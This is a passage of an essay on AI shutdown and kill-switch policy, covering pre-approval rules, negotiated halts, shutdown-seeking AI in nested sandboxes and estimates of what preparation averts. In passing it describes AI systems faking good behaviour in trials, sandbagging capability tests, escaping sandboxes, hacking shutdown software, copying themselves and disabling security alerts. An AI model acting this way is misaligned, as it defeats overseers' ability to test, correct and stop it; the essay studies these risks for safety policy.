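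### Proof of safety before training or release

Drug regulation shows how a rule can prevent a harm that nobody has recognised. In September 1960 a company applied for US approval to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the official reviewing the application, repeatedly refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate. Her concerns included nerve damage. Doctors connected the drug with severe birth defects only in late 1961, after it had harmed thousands of children in other countries.

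At the time, a drug could go on sale if the regulator did not object within 60 days, so Kelsey had to keep objecting. Congress reversed this in 1962, and a drug now has to stay off the market until the regulator approves it.

A similar rule for AI would address the no-warning case more directly than a trigger or a licence. The developer would have to show that a model was safe, so the regulator would not need evidence that it was dangerous. The rule could also cover training, which matters because some models are dangerous before anyone releases them. Hardware could help enforce it. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes chips that would not perform very large computations without a current licence, or would require a standard set of safety tests as part of any large training run.

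It is hard to know what would count as proof, because an AI planning a treacherous turn could behave well in a trial to win approval, which thalidomide could not do. One answer is to test what the model can do instead of how it behaves. A model that can't hack or plan well enough to escape is fairly safe whatever its aims, and a model that can would need stronger safeguards even if it had never misbehaved. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability made its work on safeguards more urgent. But a model could deliberately do badly on such a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

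The wording of a threshold can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's framework defines the "Critical" level partly by whether a model can find previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited were serious enough to count.

Companies can also loosen their own rules. OpenAI used to say it would not release any model posing more than a "medium risk", but it changed that policy in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Some experts praised the new policy for its clearer risk categories. Still, a rule gives little protection if the company can rewrite it when following it would be most expensive.

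Laws are harder to rewrite, but those in force require less. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers who train models with more than a certain amount of computation, including assessing and reducing serious risks. It doesn't require them to get permission before training. Ansari lists several ways to avoid this kind of threshold, such as improving an existing model with a series of smaller training runs or training a new model to imitate a larger one.

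### A halt agreed in advance

Governments could go further and stop frontier development before any emergency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that they do this in two stages. They would first build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop frontier AI worldwide on demand. They would later use it to halt frontier development until researchers had good reason to believe that development could resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades.

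An effective halt would remove the need for a warning, because nobody would build the system that might fail to give one. It would also leave fewer copies to find and shut down in an emergency. But it depends entirely on governments' willingness to act, which the argument's second premise calls into question. Barnett and Scher accept this, since they want humanity to be able to halt AI development "if and when there is political will to do so".

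Their case for building the Off Switch first is that people who disagree about a halt might still agree that the world should be able to impose one. Someone worried mainly about terrorism, for example, might want the same ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI. That seems right, but until somebody decided to use the Off Switch, it would do nothing about an AI that gave no warning.

Governments could try to make that decision early by agreeing on conditions that would automatically trigger a halt. For example, they might promise to stop all frontier training if any model copied itself outside its developer's control. They could negotiate calmly, before they knew whose model would be involved, and would have less to debate in the emergency. But a conditional halt, like a trigger in a data center, works only if there is a detectable sign. An unconditional halt doesn't need one, but governments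 would have to accept the losses from it before anything had gone wrong.

### An AI whose main goal is to be shut down

A more unusual idea is to have the AI bring about its own shutdown. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers reversing this incentive by making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had earlier explored a similar idea.

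The developers would run the AI inside two sandboxes, one within the other, and put an off button between them. They would make the outer sandbox as strong as possible and the inner one weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability could get out, reach the button and press it. An AI without such abilities could not reach the button, so it would keep working.

Developers could detect an AI that can reach the open internet, for instance, by setting up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. They could detect one that can manipulate people by giving it puzzles about what other people are thinking and granting it access to its shutdown button if it solves them. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating a real person.

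Designing an AI to seek its own shutdown would, if it worked, directly address the treacherous turn, because the AI would have good reason to use its abilities as soon as it had them.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the idea to guarantee safety. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a weaker set such that:

- any AI with at least the weaker set can get out of the inner sandbox;
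- developers test an AI between the two levels before they build anything stronger;
- that AI gets out and presses the button immediately;
- people then stop building stronger AI.

If all this holds, nobody builds the dangerous AI, because developers would already have tested a weaker one, seen it shut itself down, and stopped.

He regards these as strong assumptions. The first requires developers to think of every dangerous ability in advance. The second rules out a sudden jump in ability. The last requires people to take the shutdown seriously, even though they might be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and switch the AI back on. The proposal could therefore produce a warning that people would not otherwise get, but they could still ignore it.

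The third assumption may be the hardest to meet, because developers can't reliably give an AI exactly the goal they intend. Conitzer worries that an AI trained to complete all its tasks might put off shutting down until it had finished its other tasks, perhaps changing the world a great deal in the meantime. The agent that switched off security alerts because it had been told not to send messages is a small example of one instruction interfering with another. Even an AI with the goal of shutting down might choose a destructive method, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off.

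Even a successful shutdown could be dangerous if it came late, because people might rely on the AI for years before it found a way to reach the button, and then suddenly lose it. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI will either solve immediately or never solve. He presents the whole idea as one possible tool among several and warns that it should not give anyone the confidence to develop AI faster.

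## How much a shutdown capability adds, and in which cases

Preparing to shut down an AI system changes the outcome of an emergency only if a warning comes early enough to act on, people heed it, the shutdown reaches every copy that matters, and an improvised shutdown would have failed. A sceptic would conclude that few emergencies meet all four conditions, so preparation adds some safety, but only in marginal cases.

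This exact wording of the claim is a reconstruction, but several people have said something close to it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a kill switch would not address every risk but would set an emergency baseline for frontier developers. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act calls it common sense and adds that the risk of human extinction needs more work. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, puts it more bluntly: "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." None of them estimates how much a kill switch would add.

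### Multiplying the conditions

Consider only the events that would end in catastrophe if nobody had prepared. This leaves out every emergency that people could have handled by improvising. Let *w* be the share of these events in which a warning comes in time for a prepared response. Let *h* be the share of those warnings that people heed by ordering a shutdown soon enough, and *r* the share of those shutdowns that reach every copy that matters. The share of catastrophes that preparation averts is

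*w* × *h* × *r*.

If a warning comes in time for half of the catastrophes, people heed 40 per cent of those warnings, and half of the resulting shutdowns succeed, preparation averts 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of the catastrophes. With more pessimistic values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, it averts 0.6 per cent. Both sets of values are invented, since nobody has measured any of the three factors for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

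The pessimist gives each of the three steps some chance of working, yet on those estimates preparation fails in 994 out of 1,000 cases. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore disagree enormously about whether a kill switch is worth having.

By the same formula, preparation would avert at most 10 per cent of the pessimist's catastrophes, even if people heeded every warning and every shutdown succeeded, because no warning comes in time in the other 90 per cent. A faster switch or a clearer chain of command can't raise that limit, but better monitoring can, as can triggers that act before a person notices anything, provided there is something for them to measure.

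### Why multiplying averages gives the wrong answer

The three factors tend to rise and fall together, so multiplying their averages would give the wrong estimate. A clumsy agent leaves evidence in the logs, does something hard to excuse, and is probably still on its developer's machines. An AI that is good at hiding may also be good at explaining away what people do find, and at copying itself.

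Suppose half of the danger comes from systems like the clumsy agent, with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and half from systems with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Preparation averts 64.8 per cent of the catastrophes in the easy half and 0.2 per cent in the hard half, or 32.5 per cent overall. Multiplying the averages of the three factors (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would give only 12.5 per cent.

The averages are misleading because an event that gives a warning is more likely to belong to the easy half. In this example, nine in ten warnings come from that half, so people heed 74 per cent of all warnings rather than 50 per cent. When they order a shutdown, the case is almost certainly an easy one, and 88 per cent of their shutdowns succeed.

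Sometimes one factor is high when the other is low instead. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay prompted by the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, points out that an AI frightening enough to make people press the button might already have hacked the shutdown software or copied itself elsewhere. If people heeded only 20 per cent of mild warnings but could stop 90 per cent of the systems behind them, and the two figures were reversed for alarming warnings, they would stop 18 per cent of the systems that give a warning in either case. Multiplying the averages would wrongly give about 30 per cent.

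Differences between weak and strong systems probably raise the true figure above the product of the averages, and people's habit of waiting until a danger is obvious probably lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Where preparation changes the outcome

The 32.5 per cent figure is also too high because it includes too many easy cases, in which people might have managed without preparation.

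We can instead start with 100 dangerous events, 50 easy and 50 hard, and assume that improvisation would deal with 40 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. Without preparation, 10 easy events and 50 hard ones then end in catastrophe. At the same success rates as before, preparation averts 6.5 of these easy events and 0.1 of the hard ones, or 11 per cent of the 60. Even this may be too high, because the 10 easy events that improvisation would not deal with are probably harder than the other 40.

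A better kill switch adds little in cases like several from 2026, when shutdowns worked with little preparation. Anthropic withdrew two models in June, and OpenAI's responders stopped the July hacking tests months before the company announced Control Room. RAND's Michael Vermeer told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

Companies need good policies and monitoring as well as a switch. Eran Kahana, a fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system", and he considers better monitoring essential for catching incidents early. Finding the July attack sooner, for example, would have helped, even though improvisation was good enough for the last step.

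Dividing events into easy and hard also leaves out the intermediate cases, where preparation matters most. The table adds one, again with invented figures.

| Emergency | Improvised response succeeds | Prepared response succeeds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy agent in one data center | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Capable agent that has begun copying itself to a few known sites | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
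| Hidden system that has already spread widely | 0% | 1% | 1 point |

With 100 events of each type, improvisation fails 190 times, and preparation prevents 49 of those failures, or about 26 per cent. Of the 49, 40 are in the middle row. The sceptics are therefore right that most of the benefit comes from borderline cases, but that doesn't make the benefit small, because its size depends on how common those cases are.

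Events in the middle row may be rare if, as Gruetzemacher expects, an AI that spreads beyond one data center seldom stops at two or three. If only 2 events in 100 belonged in that row and the rest were split evenly between the other two rows, preparation would avert about 9 per cent of the catastrophes. But every emergency that starts in a data center and spreads may pass through the middle row, even if only briefly, and a company that responds faster has a better chance of catching it there.

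### Whether a small margin is worth the cost

One reply to the sceptics is that a shutdown capability is worth having even if it adds only a little protection. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe in the next ten years, averting 0.6 per cent of such catastrophes, as the pessimist estimates, is worth $1.5 billion on average, and averting 10 per cent is worth $25 billion. A system like Control Room probably costs far less than either. The benefit is larger still for human extinction. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, averting 0.6 per cent of such cases is equivalent to saving about 480,000 of the 8 billion people alive today.

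A shutdown capability can also do damage if someone uses it by mistake or hackers get control of it. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece against Lieu's bill, seems to exaggerate this risk in its title, but a milder version of the claim is reasonable. If having the power to shut down AI nationwide created a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken shutdown costing $50 billion, the expected damage would be $2.5 billion. That exceeds the $1.5 billion benefit on the pessimist's figures but is only a tenth of the benefit on the more hopeful ones.

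So a very low estimate of the margin can count against the largest shutdown powers without counting against small ones, where mistakes are cheap.

The reply has another weakness. If a tiny reduction in an enormous harm justifies a kill switch, it also justifies many other precautions, and a company can't pay for all of them. It should compare improving the switch with the next best use of the same engineers. If they could prevent 2 per cent of the catastrophes by protecting the model's weights from theft, and 0.6 per cent by improving the switch, they should work on the weights first.

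### Preparing for the worlds where preparation works

Another reply is that people should concentrate on the situations they can affect. It came up in an online debate about whether AI progress would be gradual or sudden. One participant thought that planning for gradual progress was a way of avoiding an unpleasant truth. He argued that if survival is hard in the world we live in, people should try to survive in that world instead of hoping to be in an easier one.

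The other participant answered with an example in which he is 80 per cent confident that progress will be gradual. One strategy has a 50 per cent chance of working if progress is gradual and no chance if it is sudden, so its overall chance is 40 per cent. Another has a 5 per cent chance in either case. He would choose the first, even though it would fail if progress were sudden, which is the case he fears most.

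The first strategy is better as long as the chance of gradual progress is above 10 per cent, since 10 per cent of 50 is 5. Someone who is fairly sure that a dangerous AI would give no warning could therefore favour preparing for one that does. Shutdown measures may be worth developing even if they would be useless against a superintelligence that gives no warning, provided that little else would work against it either.

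The example is less convincing if people in the favourable world would solve the problem anyway. Gradual progress gives governments more time and more incidents to learn from, so they might build shutdown systems later even if nobody urges them to now. If their chance of success would be 45 per cent without early preparation and 50 per cent with it, early preparation adds 5 points in the favourable world, or 4 points after multiplying by the 80 per cent. The strategy that adds 5 points everywhere is then slightly better. This is the same correction as leaving out emergencies that improvisation could handle.

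People may also choose beliefs that fit their plans. An engineer who has spent two years on a kill switch has a motive to believe that AI will give warnings, and the result of his calculation is reliable only if the 80 per cent he starts with is. In practice, nobody has to choose a single strategy. A government can fund shutdown drills and support research that would help if no warning came.

### Preparation that is useful for more than emergencies

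Some kinds of preparation raise the three factors. A drill makes it more likely that officials will act on a warning, and a register of AI chips makes it more likely that a shutdown will reach every large data center. *Q&A* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a framework for tracking signs of loss of control and reporting them to policymakers before the point of no return. If the framework works, more warnings will arrive in time and officials will be readier to believe them.

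Because the factors multiply, raising one helps more when the others are high. Raising *h* from 0.4 to 0.6 in the hopeful example increases the share averted from 10 to 15 per cent, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 in the pessimist's example increases the share only from 0.6 to 1 per cent. A pessimist about warnings therefore has little reason to pay for drills whose only purpose is to get officials to respond to warnings.

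However, much of the preparation for a shutdown has other uses. Barnett and colleagues examined five plans for halting dangerous AI, ranging from a pause in making new chips to a system in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They say all five require substantial control over computing power, through chip tracking, data center monitoring or limits on manufacturing. A register of chips would be useful for any of them.

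A planned halt doesn't depend on *w*, since governments could start one without waiting for a warning shot, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its researchers' proposal suggests. If we add to the pessimist's figures a 5 per cent chance that governments will use the same chip register for a halt that succeeds, that chance would be worth about eight times as much as the register's use in emergencies.

Someone who opposes a halt may see this as a reason to oppose chip tracking too. Malo Bourgon of MIRI addressed this worry before a committee of Canadian MPs. He conceded that "branding is hard" and said that building an off switch wouldn't mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Building the switch and using it are separate decisions, but a critic could reply that governments tend to use the powers they have. Barnett and colleagues themselves describe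 such measures as a significant expansion of international authority over AI.

Some preparation for a shutdown could be useful even to people who have no interest in a halt. One proposal would require large data centers to declare, before they connect to the grid, which workloads operators could safely interrupt and which ones hospitals, banks or emergency services depend on. Grid companies could use the list when electricity is short. In an AI emergency, officials could use it to see what a shutdown would disrupt, which would make it easier to order one. Hydro-Québec, a public utility in Canada, offers a partial precedent by putting cryptocurrency miners above 50 kilowatts in a separate rate category.

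### Whether a kill switch makes people careless

The calculation so far assumes that preparing for an emergency doesn't make one more likely. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because they are protected from the cost, and safety researchers call a similar effect risk compensation. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) applies both ideas to AI agents. If software can cheaply undo an agent's mistakes, its designers have less reason to prevent them, especially when someone else pays to undo them. Similarly, a company that can stop any job in 35 seconds might give its agents more freedom than it otherwise would.

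A little carelessness could cancel out the benefit of a weak safeguard. If a switch averts 10 per cent of catastrophes, it does net harm once false confidence in it makes dangerous events about 11 per cent more common, since 1.11 × 0.9 is about 1. If it averts only 0.6 per cent, an increase of just over 0.6 per cent is enough. False confidence is therefore most dangerous if the sceptics are right that the switch can do little.

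A politician's remark and a company's sales claim suggest overconfidence in shutdown, but they don't show that anyone has neglected prevention as a result. President Trump has said of dangerous AI systems that people will "always have something to stop them", Axios reports. The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the product's stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

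Direct evidence is missing, so the best available evidence comes from other fields. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes a lack of studies of how much AI companies invest in safety, and says there is mixed evidence that protected companies take more risks.

The idea of risk compensation owes much to the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 evaluated 29 American car safety standards, including seat belts. He concluded that drivers had offset the benefit by driving more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, reports that later work proved his results wrong.

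Some experiments do find that people take more risks when wearing safety equipment. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, and mounted it on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, even though a helmet offered no protection in that task. Results outside the laboratory vary more. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews some studies in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and others in which men rode faster. It also cites a pooled analysis of injuries that found helmets protected cyclists, with little sign of harm.

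The evidence from medicine is similar. Circumcision reduces a man's risk of catching HIV from women, and doctors worried that circumcised men would take more sexual risks. *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* cites a pooled analysis of trials and cohort studies that found no such increase for at least two years, though some individual studies found possible signs of one.

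Cyclists and patients suffer most of the harm if they are careless, whereas an AI company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a closer comparison because it is an emergency measure against a shared danger. Critics fear that the prospect of it will weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* tested this with a game in which groups could pay to reduce a shared risk. Players who also had the option of geoengineering invested more in prevention on average than players without it. An experiment on Facebook with about 340,000 people found little effect in either direction on support for an environmental charity.

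The economic model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) is less reassuring. In this model, geoengineering that is certain to continue lowers the price of carbon, which discourages research into clean energy and into removing carbon dioxide from the air. A risk that geoengineering will suddenly stop can revive research into carbon removal, but only late. In the main scenario, geoengineering holds that research back until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with about 430 today.

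If AI companies respond in the same way, a switch that everyone trusts would discourage prevention more than one with well-known weaknesses. That is a good reason to publish the results of failed drills. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes counting each automatic correction against the record of the agent that caused it, and companies could also adopt this idea. A company that had to explain every emergency stop to its regulator, as airlines record near misses, would find it harder to rely on the switch instead of taking care.

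On this evidence, false confidence is a plausible danger but not a well established one. In 2026, OpenAI built a switch while also improving its monitoring and holding back a model, but nobody knows how much more cautious it would have been without the switch.

### A plan for governments that wake up late

Barnett and colleagues have outlined a two-stage plan, which they call Last-minute Wake-up, in case leaders do almost nothing until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm.

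1. Governments deal with the immediate emergency. They find the hardware running the dangerous system, turn it off and limit the system's spread.
2. They set up a worldwide system for monitoring computing power, with strict limits on how much of it anyone may use to train AI. They also restrict research into more efficient algorithms and keep the most capable models from spreading. If existing models are dangerous, they may have to control who runs or modifies them too.

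The plan assumes that governments will ignore early warnings. Barnett and colleagues think an emergency may, unfortunately, be necessary before governments worry enough to consider a halt. This assumption makes the plan more realistic than one that requires leaders to act on theory alone. But the plan works only if the event that alarms governments is survivable and comes before the point of no return, when a halt is still possible.

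When the first emergency is survivable, the *w* × *h* × *r* calculation can greatly understate the benefit, because it counts one event at a time. A chip register that lets a government get through that emergency and then limit training could also prevent later ones, including some that would have come without warning.

Both stages require preparation. Officials need to know where the chips are and whom to call for the first stage, and they need a way to check what a data center is doing for the second. Barnett and colleagues explain that the second stage could mean turning chips off completely or letting some verified work continue, depending on how developed the technology is. They give software-based monitoring and controls built into chips their lowest grade for readiness. If an emergency came before those tools were ready, governments might have to choose between turning off a great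 deal of harmless computing and trusting operators to obey.

MIRI warns that the infrastructure for a halt could take years to build. Suppose it takes three years, and two years of that work can be done before anyone decides to halt AI. Suppose also that leaders make that decision 18 months before a halt would be too late. If the early work is already done, they need one more year and finish with six months to spare, but if nobody has started, they finish 18 months too late.

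Governments could prepare early even if they end up acting late, because the early work needs far less agreement than a halt does. A few officials could start collecting chip makers' shipping records while most of their colleagues still thought the danger remote. The records would also have to cover chips already sold, which become harder to trace each time an owner resells them.
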